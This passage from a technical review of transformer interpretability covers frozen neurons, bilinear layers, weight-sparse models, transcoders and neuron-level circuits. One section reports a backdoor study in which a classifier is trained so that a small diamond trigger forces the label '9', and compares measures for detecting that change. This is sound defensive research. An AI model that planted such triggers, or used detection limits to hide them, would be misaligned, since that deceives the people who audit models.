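A more common approach leaves each MLP layer unexpanded, as a node in a graph, and studies the connections between nodes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this for a two-layer model with one attention head and one MLP per layer. The model reads a sequence of states, with ten possible states, and predicts the next one. A Markov chain generates the sequence, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each training sequence comes from one of K fixed chains.

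The model can solve this task by generalising, which means estimating the probabilities from the current sequence, or by memorising, which means working out which of the K chains it is seeing and recalling that chain's probabilities. Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four strategies. The model's predictions came close to each of the four at different values of K and lengths of training.

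If every layer is a single node, the graph has 15 edges. The first attention layer has one input, the first MLP layer two, the second attention layer three, the second MLP layer four and the unembedding five. Gibson and colleagues then split the attention layers, making queries and keys separate nodes. Values are linear once the attention pattern and the normalisation scale are fixed, so the second attention layer's output splits into three terms, one for each input.

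| Node that reads | Incoming edges |
|---|---|
| First attention layer, queries and keys | 1 + 1 |
| First MLP layer | 2 |
| Second attention layer, queries and keys | 3 + 3 |
| Second MLP layer | 6 |
| Unembedding | 7 |
| Total | 23 |

To find out which edges matter, the researchers replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the edges with large effects, ablated all the others together, and then tried adding or removing single edges. This gave one circuit per strategy:

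| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | The first attention layer averages the states, and the first MLP layer turns the average into logits |
| Generalise from pairs | An induction head takes its queries, keys and values from the first MLP layer, and the second MLP layer helps turn the result into logits |
| Memorise using single states | The first attention layer averages the states, and the two MLP layers combine the average with the current state to recall a chain |
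| Memorise using pairs | The first attention layer fetches the previous state, the first MLP layer encodes the pair, the second attention layer averages these codes, and the second MLP layer decodes the average together with the current state |

The last circuit needs its first MLP layer. The repeating sequences ABAB… and AABB… contain equal numbers of As and Bs. If the code for a pair of consecutive states were linear, it would be the sum of one vector for the previous state and another for the current state. Its average would depend only on how often each state occurs, so over long sequences it would be the same for both. But a neuron that computes ReLU(p + c − 1), where p is 1 if the previous state is A and c is 1 if the current state is A, is active only for the pair AA. Its average activation is 0 for the first sequence and about ¼ for the second.

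The researchers tested the rest of this account by inserting the averaged code from a sequence generated by one chain while the model processed a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities, so the code identifies the chain.

Generalising from pairs doesn't require the first MLP layer. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified attention-only model whose prediction is a weighted sum of four paths: the direct path, one through each head and one through both. It learned the same strategy as the ordinary model, with the same abrupt improvement during training. But in the ordinary model, the induction head's inputs still passed through the MLP layer. This supports the concern that many heads in ordinary models depend on MLP layers, even when attention alone could do the same job.

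The small circuits didn't always account for the model's behaviour. Gibson and colleagues traced the memorising circuits in a model trained on 32 chains. In models that memorised 64 or 128 chains using pairs, the corresponding circuit performed poorly on its own, and adding single edges helped only a little. Inserting the averaged code still changed the predictions as expected, so the general explanation is probably right, but the model was also using connections that the circuit left out.

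The graph also shows which vectors enter an MLP layer, but not what the layer computes from them. To investigate this, the researchers built a smaller model of the memorising circuit and varied its MLP layers. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder caused a tenfold drop in the number of chains at which memorising still beat generalising. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder barely changed that number. Memorising therefore seems to be limited mainly by recalling a chain's probabilities rather than by recognising the chain.

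### Freezing the neurons

The other way to handle the nonlinear function is to freeze the neurons, just as frozen attention freezes attention patterns. We run the model on a prompt, record each neuron's input z and output φ(z), and replace the function with multiplication by φ(z)/z. This is the last rule in the ReLU table. The MLP layer becomes the matrix W_O^m D W_I, where D is a diagonal matrix of the recorded ratios. Every layer is then linear, so the path sum again extends from tokens to logits.

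In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) apply this to an entire transformer, also freezing the attention patterns and normalisation scales. The result is one linear operator with a separate matrix for every pair of input and output positions. For 128 tokens and a stream of width 768, it has about 9.7 billion entries. Partly because this takes so much memory, they tested only models of up to about a billion parameters.

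Multiplying the operator out into paths makes the earlier counting problem worse. Each block of GPT-2 small now has 13 choices at the attention layer and two at the MLP layer, so there are 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, paths, compared with 2.3 × 10¹³ through attention alone. Counting every neuron as a separate route raises the total to about 10⁵⁵ paths.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtains such an operator for much larger models by treating the attention weights, the normalisation scales and part of each activation function as constants when computing the Jacobian. Multiplying this "detached" Jacobian by the input embeddings reproduced the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce them. The algebra guarantees the close match, so it confirms that the code works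 but is little evidence about the models.

A frozen neuron can give the wrong output as soon as the input changes. Many current models use SiLU (also called Swish), which is φ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 1 its output is 0.73, so a neuron frozen there multiplies every input by 0.73. For an input of −1 this gives −0.73, but the true value is −0.27.

Small changes cause errors too. At z = 1.1 the true output is 0.825, but the frozen neuron gives 0.804 because its slope is wrong. The ordinary derivative at z = 1 is 0.93, and extrapolating from the known output with this slope gives 0.824. But multiplying the input of 1 by the derivative gives 0.93 instead of the true output of 0.73, which the frozen neuron reproduces. "Locally linear" is therefore a misleading description of Golden's operator. As Golden explains, it reproduces the output only at the input where he computed it, not at nearby inputs,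 and he has to recompute it for every sequence. A frozen ReLU neuron, by contrast, stays exact until its input changes sign, because its ratio of output to input is 1 for every positive input and 0 for every negative one.

Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the input changes from X to X + ε. If F is the model and T_X is the operator frozen at X, then

‖T_X(X + ε) − F(X + ε)‖ ≤ ‖T_X‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖.

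The bound is never smaller than the error of predicting that the output doesn't change at all, because its last term is that error. The frozen operator may be more accurate than that prediction in practice, as it is in the SiLU example at 1.1, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

Even on the original prompt, different path sums can reproduce the output exactly but assign it to different paths. For each neuron, the gated MLP layers in Llama 3 take two linear readings of the stream and multiply the SiLU of the first by the second. Suppose the first reading is 1 and the second is 2, so the product is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46. Golden freezes the SiLU output, which assigns the whole 1.46 to paths that feed the second reading. But if the first reading changed to −1, the product would become −0.54, so the paths that feed the first reading matter too. Freezing the second reading and SiLU's output-to-input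 ratio of 0.73 instead would assign the whole 1.46 to those paths and reproduce the output just as exactly. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their way of freezing activations for its simplicity.

### What holds beyond one prompt

| Claim | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| The entries of W_I W_E and W_I W_OV^h W_E describe paths from tokens into neurons | Every prompt, though attention weights and normalisation scales change how much each entry counts |
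| Neurons in the last MLP layer add fixed directions to the logits | Every prompt, up to the final normalisation scale |
| Each MLP layer receives the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs | Every prompt |
| A particular edge in the graph matters | The kind of prompts on which researchers tested it |
| A frozen operator reproduces the output as a sum of paths | The prompt on which researchers recorded it |

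The last row describes what the algebra guarantees, but a frozen operator may still be useful on similar prompts. Atad and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B on relations such as the one between "teacher" and "school". They averaged the operators from three examples of a relation and applied the average to new examples. On most relations, the averaged operator matched the model's top answer more often than an earlier method based on ordinary Jacobians did. On a few, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods did little better than guessing.

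They also used the operator to rank input tokens by importance, then masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the model's final vector moved. On BERT, which reads text in both directions, their two versions scored 0.158 and 0.101, while eight methods that combine attention patterns all scored below 0.09. On decoder-only models, the kind for which Elhage and colleagues developed path expansion, the operator always came first or second, but the results were less conclusive. Atad and colleagues suggest that these models rely mostly on nearby tokens, which would make the masking test less informative.

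## Transformers redesigned so that their weights can be read

A frozen operator leaves the model unchanged, but it gives an exact sum for only one prompt. Researchers can instead redesign the model so that they can learn what it does from its weights, without choosing a prompt first.

### Rewriting neurons as attention heads

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that an attention head can exactly replace a neuron whose activation function is SiLU. The head's queries, keys and values are single numbers. Each position can attend only to itself and to an added bias token, which is the same in every text.

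Let w be the neuron's row of the MLP layer's first matrix, so its input at a position is z = w · x. The head gives the position itself a score of z and the bias token a score of 0. The softmax then gives the position itself a weight of

e^z / (e^z + 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = sigmoid(z).

The head's value is z at that position and 0 at the bias token, so the weighted average is

sigmoid(z) · z + (1 − sigmoid(z)) · 0 = z · sigmoid(z) = SiLU(z).

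The head multiplies this number by the neuron's output weights and adds the result to the stream, just as the neuron would. At z = 1, for example, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the average is 0.73. (Huben and Morris use scores of 0 and −z, which give the same weights because a softmax depends only on differences between scores.)

A rescaled SiLU approximates GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, to within about 0.02, and a steep enough SiLU approximates ReLU arbitrarily closely. The proof doesn't cover the gated MLP layers used in many current models.

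Each neuron needs its own one-dimensional head. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, so the rewritten model would have 36,864 of these heads in addition to its original 144.

Any transformer with this kind of MLP layer can therefore be called attention-only, so the label doesn't make a model readable. Huben and Morris suggest applying the techniques for attention-only models to the new heads, but those techniques only recover what was already known about the neurons. Freezing a new head's attention pattern fixes sigmoid(z), the SiLU neuron's ratio of output to input, so it is the same as freezing the neuron and fails in the same way when the input changes. Because the bias token never varies, expanding the head's attention score only gives the neuron's input weights. The difficulty is now in the attention pattern instead of the activation function. The models of Elhage and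 colleagues were probably easier to read because they had at most two layers and few heads, not because a softmax is simpler than SiLU.

The construction is also unlike anything a model would normally learn. Standard attention lets a position attend to all earlier ones, so restricting it to two positions requires a special mask. Huben and Morris show that the weights can approximate this mask to any accuracy, but doing so adds one stream coordinate per position in the text. They expect such a model to train poorly, though they trained no models. The proof also requires normalisation that excludes the bias token and its extra coordinate, which ordinary LayerNorm would not do.

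### Removing the activation function

Removing the SiLU from a gated MLP layer leaves a bilinear layer, which multiplies its two linear readings of the stream directly. Its hidden activations are

(Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

A third matrix, P, maps them back to the stream.

Unlike ReLU, this function can be multiplied out. Suppose one path adds 2 to both of a neuron's readings and another adds −1.5 to both. The neuron's output is

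(2 − 1.5)² = 4 − 3 − 3 + 2.25 = 0.25.

The weights determine every term, so nobody has to choose a rule for dividing the output. But the two −3 terms belong to the pair of paths, not to either path alone, because a bilinear layer expands into a sum over pairs of paths.

With thousands of neurons there are far too many pairs to inspect. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce the problem by looking at one output direction u at a time, such as the unembedding direction of a token. If w_a and v_a are the two sets of reading weights of neuron a, and p_a is its column of P, the layer's output along u is

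x^T Q x, where Q = Σ_a (u · p_a) w_a v_a^T.

This expression is called a quadratic form. Replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose doesn't change the result, because x^T Q x is a single number and so equals x^T Q^T x. The averaged matrix is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors e_i of length 1, and

x^T Q x = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)².

Each term now depends on a single direction of the input, and no cross terms remain.

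Take a neuron that computes x_1 · x_2. Its matrix and the symmetric version are

[ 0 1 ; 0 0 ] and [ 0 ½ ; ½ 0 ].

The symmetric matrix has an eigenvalue of ½ along (1, 1)/√2 and −½ along (1, −1)/√2, so

x_1 x_2 = ¼ (x_1 + x_2)² − ¼ (x_1 − x_2)².

For x = (3, 2) this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. When one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue have similar magnitudes, the layer roughly computes a product, which is large only if both inputs are present.

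Pearce and colleagues first applied this to small networks that classify handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. For the digit 5, the top two responded to its horizontal upper stroke at different positions. Models trained without added noise had eigenvectors concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting that the researchers could see without running the model. They used these eigenvectors to design changes to the edge pixels that made the model misclassify digits.

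Deep language models are harder to interpret from their weights because few output directions in the middle of the network have a known meaning. Pearce and colleagues found these directions with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a feature that is active on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". It needs both a negation and a feature that would otherwise promote negative words. Its two largest eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are similar in size and opposite in sign, as expected when two inputs are multiplied. An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and at 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active.

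The researchers picked this example because it was clear, but they also tested many features in models of up to 335 million parameters. Two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on most features, again counting only tokens on which the feature was active. The result depends heavily on the dictionary. When they trained an autoencoder for 16 times as long, its reconstruction error barely changed, but the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The quadratic forms are computed exactly from the weights, but choosing which ones to examine still requires data.

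### Comparing whole networks by their weights

Bilinear MLP layers still leave the softmax in attention. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replace it by multiplying two sets of attention scores:

A = (X^T Q_L^T K_L X) ⊙ (X^T Q_R^T K_R X).

X has one column per position, and the two pairs of query and key matrices are Q_L, K_L and Q_R, K_R. A mask still hides later positions. The resulting attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

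Every score in A contains four copies of the input, and the value it multiplies contains a fifth. The output of a bilinear attention layer is therefore a polynomial of degree 5 in its input, compared with degree 2 for a bilinear MLP layer. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, because each polynomial takes the previous one as its input. Two attention layers have degree 5² = 25, and 12 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer, have degree (5 × 2)^12 = 10^12.

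Such a model computes a polynomial whose coefficients are the same for every prompt, so nothing needs to be frozen. But writing out all the coefficients is impractical. Four bilinear MLP layers in a stream of width 768 compute a polynomial of degree 16, and a full table of its coefficients would need about 10^46 entries for each output. Ordinary normalisation would also stop the output from being a polynomial, because it divides by a number that depends on the input. In their language model, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise only once, before the unembedding, using a scale computed from the first token.

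They avoid the full table by asking a narrower question: how similar are two models? Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two models' coefficient tables. For two bilinear neurons (l · x)(r · x) and (l′ · x)(r′ · x), the inner product of the tables is

½ [(l · l′)(r · r′) + (l · r′)(r · l′)].

If one neuron computes x_1 · x_2 and the other x_2 · x_1, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. The tensor similarity is 1, as it should be, whereas comparing the raw weights in order gives 0. For later layers, the method replaces the dot products with the inner products already calculated for the previous layer, so it never builds the full table. Rotating the stream between two layers doesn't change the result.

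A similarity of 1 guarantees that two models compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. But models with several layers can compute the same function and still have a low similarity, because the calculation ignores the order of inputs only within each layer to remain feasible. For example, one two-layer model could compute (x_1 x_2)(x_3 x_4) and another (x_1 x_3)(x_2 x_4). The two products are always equal, but the calculation gives the models a similarity of 0.

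The main practical test was a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training it on data in which a small black diamond meant "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated checkpoints saved before the backdoor training from those saved after it.

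| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best when the trigger is already known and is nearly useless otherwise. Tensor similarity needs no images and also indicates the affected digit, but it doesn't identify the trigger or the weights responsible. The researchers next propose measuring similarity between individual paths, which would extend the framework of Elhage and colleagues to models with bilinear MLP layers.

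### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) keep a fairly standard architecture but restrict its connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Suppose a component reads the stream with weights (1, 0). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0.71, 0.71), so the same computation needs two nonzero weights instead of one. The limit therefore favours putting each feature on as few coordinates as possible, whichever optimiser is used. A penalty on the absolute size of each weight would also favour the axes, because the total rises from 1 to 1.41. Ordinary weight decay would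 not, because it depends on the sum of squares, which is 1 in both cases.

The architecture also privileges the stream's coordinate basis. When a layer reads from or writes to the stream, an activation function keeps only the largest quarter or so of the coordinates and sets the rest to zero, so adjacent weights can't compensate for a rotation of the stream. Gao and colleagues also chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm so that zeros would have "a privileged meaning in the residual stream", since subtracting a mean would make them nonzero. They found that the kurtosis of the stream's activations rose as the weights became sparser. Adam may account for some of the kurtosis in these models, but it doesn't readily explain why kurtosis rises with sparsity.

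Single coordinates become meaningful in these models. One model uses two neurons in its first MLP layer to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark in Python code. One detects any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

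Researchers used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake the model would make. In this circuit, a head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and writes the result to coordinate 1249 of the stream, which represents nesting depth. Averaging over a longer text weakens the signal, so they expected the model to close only one bracket at the end of a long nested list. It did, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. This supports the circuit more strongly than a diagram would, because the researchers derived the failure from the circuit before observing it.

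Across 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues compared the smallest circuits that reached a given accuracy in the sparse model and in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. They tested the circuits by fixing every node outside the circuit at its average value, which they acknowledge is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day, and the more complex ones still contained nodes with several functions.

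Readable circuits don't imply that most individual weights are readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single MLP weights and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". A rule passed only if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text and applied to no more than half of all positions.

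| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a rule that held up, though most nonzero weights did not. The rules describe when a weight matters but don't describe what it contributes.

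### Limiting values to between 0 and 1

The entries of an ordinary head's value vector have no fixed meaning. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tries to give them one by passing each value through a sigmoid:

v = sigmoid(W_V x).

Every entry now lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the degree to which some feature is present at a token. A second version splits the values into two halves, A and B, and computes A ⊙ B for "A and B" and A ⊙ (1 − B) for "A but not B". Two small penalties during training push values toward zero by default and away from the middle of the range.

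The sigmoid gives a privileged basis to the value vectors but not to the residual stream, because W_V can still absorb a rotation of the stream before the sigmoid acts. It also makes the head's output nonlinear in the stream even when the attention pattern is frozen, so W_O and W_V no longer combine into a single OV matrix. Oskin's design makes each entry of the value vectors easier to name, but it loses the linearity that Elhage and colleagues used to multiply heads together in path expansion.

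He leaves W_O unrestricted because of a problem with an earlier design, in which he tied each head's output to the vocabulary so that anyone could read it as a list of tokens. The heads in that design learned to promote common tokens by a constant amount, regardless of the text.

In the new designs, 44–62% of value entries varied with the text and were usually close to 0 or 1. Oskin calls these entries "selective", a weaker standard than having a clear meaning. About half of the selective entries he examined responded to a recognisable category, such as people or abstract concepts. He could not compare the share of selective entries with that in ordinary heads, because the measure requires values with fixed limits, which ordinary heads lack.

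Oskin then combined these heads with MLP layers built from similar logical operations. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicted "worst" with a probability of 0.83. Two of the main contributors were a unit that promotes superlatives and one that promotes negations. The superlative unit computes "A but not B", where A and B both respond mainly to words such as "the" and "my". Oskin says he doesn't know why that combination promotes superlatives, so knowing the operation did not explain the unit. In the combined models, about two thirds of the attention values hardly varied with the text, especially in the early layers.

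### What the designs cost

Most of the evidence on performance comes from the works above. More comes from *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026), which trained language models with both bilinear MLP layers and bilinear attention.

| Design | Largest model | Cost compared with an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons rewritten as heads | None trained | One head per neuron |
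| Bilinear MLP layers, trained from scratch | 335 million parameters | About 6% more data for the same loss, but no more training time (measured at 30 million) |
| Bilinear MLP layers, by fine-tuning | 1.1 billion parameters | Loss about 0.05 higher after 400 million tokens |
| Bilinear MLP layers and attention | 500 million parameters | About 4% more data for the same loss |
| Tensor similarity on a language model | 2.9 million parameters, two attention layers | Not reported |
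| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times more computation |
| Values between 0 and 1, with logical MLP layers | 125 million parameters | Little or none at first, possibly some with longer training |

Riggs's 4% figure is uncertain, and he puts the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better. Oskin reports no measurable loss of quality, but he trained each design only once. After one pass through the data, his combined models predicted the last word of a passage about as well as an ordinary model, which was right 25.4% of the time. After a second pass, the ordinary model reached 27.5%, while the two combined models he kept training reached 26.2% and 26.4%. Some mixtures of limited and ordinary heads also fail to train. With nine limited heads and three ordinary ones per layer, the limited heads got stuck near 0 or 1 and the ordinary heads wrote ever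 larger vectors until training broke down.

Bilinear models take little enough compute to train at a useful size, but exact comparisons of whole language models have only reached 2.9 million parameters. Sparse models have the clearest circuits but need by far the most compute. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary models, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense matrices.

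They have therefore begun using sparse models to study ordinary ones, by training a sparse model alongside an existing model with a learned map between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's coordinate for quotation type from "double" to "single" and mapped the change into a four-layer ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

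## Which units to follow inside MLP layers

Researchers who trace paths through an ordinary transformer must choose which units to follow in each MLP layer. A whole layer is a coarse unit because it combines everything the layer does. Neurons are the obvious finer unit, since they form a privileged basis. After 2021, much of the field abandoned neurons and trained additional models to find better units. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons and found them more useful than expected.

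### Why researchers set neurons aside

Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) recalls a well-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed just as hard to interpret. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, short explanations from GPT-4 captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), researchers also moved away from neurons because representations seemed to change from layer to layer and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons.

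If superposition causes the mixing, the units to follow are directions in the space of neurons, and a layer can have more of these directions than neurons. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes them as an "overcomplete linear basis". A sparse autoencoder tries to find them. It converts a vector of activations x into a long list of feature activations,

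f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc),

and rebuilds x approximately by adding up one fixed vector per feature, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes most of the entries to zero.

Any direction can be a feature, so the method also works on the residual stream, which has no architecturally privileged basis. But the resulting dictionary is tied to one model's coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one run of Pythia-70M to runs with different random seeds, and it reconstructed their residual streams less accurately than a constant average would. Rotating the new activations to match the original run's restored almost all of the accuracy. A general rotation can apparently match separately trained models, at least in models this small, although Sweeney had found that reordering coordinates and flipping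 their signs could not.

### Paths between learned features

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector without explaining how an MLP layer produced it. A transcoder reads the layer's input and predicts its output:

MLP(x) ≈ Σ_k f_k d_k,

where f_k is the activation of feature k and d_k is the fixed vector it writes. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer but writes a separate vector to the output of that MLP layer and each later one.

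Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, show paths between these features on a single prompt. Researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, so everything between the point where one feature writes and the point where another reads is linear. Before its own nonlinear function, a target feature t therefore receives

a_t = Σ_s f_s (e_t · M_st d_s) + embedding term + error term + constant.

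Here s runs over the earlier features, e_t is the vector with which the target reads the stream, and M_st carries a vector from s to t through the frozen attention layers in between. This has the same form as the expansion of a neuron's input, except that most paths now start at features instead of tokens. The MLP layers in between don't appear in M_st because their features have their own terms in the sum. (If a source feature writes to several layers, its contributions through all of them add up.)

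The transcoder only approximates the MLP layer, so the error term adds back what it missed to make the sum exact. But this term is a vector with no interpretation. If two features contribute 1.5 and −0.5 to a target's input and the errors contribute 0.4, the input is 1.4, and more than a quarter of it is unexplained.

These errors can be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder. The modified model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after using 10% of its training compute.

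Because an attribution graph freezes the attention patterns, it can show that information moved from one position to another, but not how the model computed the attention weights. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to choose which answer to attend to. They write that "all of the interesting logic is involved in this choice", and the graph leaves that logic out. Each connection in a graph built only from cross-layer transcoders also sums every route through every attention head, so it doesn't show which heads carried the information.

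Jermyn and colleagues tried adding sparse autoencoder features for the attention layers' outputs. These features showed the layer and position of each attention step, but not why the heads attended where they did, and they helped less than the researchers had hoped. The team also trained transcoders in which each feature moves between positions using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that several heads often perform one function together. The researchers present all these results as preliminary.

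### Subject-verb agreement in the neuron basis

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. Each reads and writes along almost the same directions as its neuron and is active when that neuron is. The remaining features varied between training runs of the transcoder and didn't match the MLP layer's derivatives, though many of them represented concepts that no single neuron did.

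*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly. Researchers had compared learned features with the MLP layer's output coordinates, which are those of the residual stream and so not privileged. If a privileged basis helps, tracing the neurons themselves should give smaller circuits.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four tasks in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb:

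| Task | Original sentence | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

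For each task, the researchers scored every node on 300 sentence pairs and took the highest-scoring nodes as the circuit. They counted the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two nodes. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs, measuring the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To remove a node, they fixed it at its average value.

Let m_full be the average logit difference in the intact model and m_none the difference with every node removed. Let m_circuit be the difference with only the circuit left working, and m_rest the difference with only the circuit removed. Then

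faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the task as well as the whole model, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. (Lower completeness is better, despite the name.) Suppose the intact model's difference is 4.0 and removing everything leaves 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model gives 0.6, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5 ≈ 0.94 and completeness is 0.1/3.5 ≈ 0.03.

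At similar scores, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results. These results support the idea that the privileged basis matters, but the comparison changes the number of coordinates as well as the axes. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. Rotating the neuron activations at random and tracing the rotated coordinates would more cleanly separate the effect of the axes from the effect of the number of coordinates.

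In this first comparison, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. The researchers had scored the nodes with integrated gradients, which averages derivatives at several points between a node's values on the two sentences. They then switched to RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP freezes the attention patterns, normalisation scales and the sigmoid part of each SiLU, then multiplies the change in each node's activation by the derivative with respect to that activation in the frozen model.

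In gated MLP layers, RelP also halves the derivatives. Even with the sigmoid frozen, a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, so multiplying each reading by its full derivative and adding the results would give twice the neuron's output. In the earlier example of a gated neuron with an output of 1.46, RelP assigns 0.73 to each reading, whereas Golden's method assigns all 1.46 to one of them. The even split is still a convention, but it affects only which neurons the researchers select, because they test the selected circuit in the original, unfrozen model.

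With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the advantage of the learned features disappeared. The model has about 459,000 neurons, each of which can count as a separate node at every position. Using neurons also avoids the error terms that come with learned features, and researchers can trace neurons at any point in training without fitting a new dictionary. But the test used only neurons as nodes and left the attention layers intact, so the 200 neurons don't explain how the model finds the subject of the sentence.

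Connections are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness, far too many for anyone to read.

The neurons are only partly interpretable. In the task with a prepositional phrase, the important neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural, while those at the last word were in the late layers and tracked verb form. Automatically generated descriptions often missed this. For example, the description of the top-scoring neuron at the subject mentions the token "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts", but when the researchers inspected the neuron's strongest examples, they found that large negative activations marked plural subjects in English.

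Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers a two-step question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model using cross-layer transcoders. When Arora's team suppressed the "Texas" group, their model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing just one "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These results are good evidence for the groups' roles, but they don't explain the other 234 neurons.

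### Neurons in ordinary text

All four agreement tasks use fixed templates, so the subject and verb appear in the same positions every time and a small circuit is easier to find. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, taken mostly from web pages and Wikipedia, instead of choosing tasks. They recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token, then searched for communities, which are groups of up to 128 neurons that were influential together more often than chance would predict.

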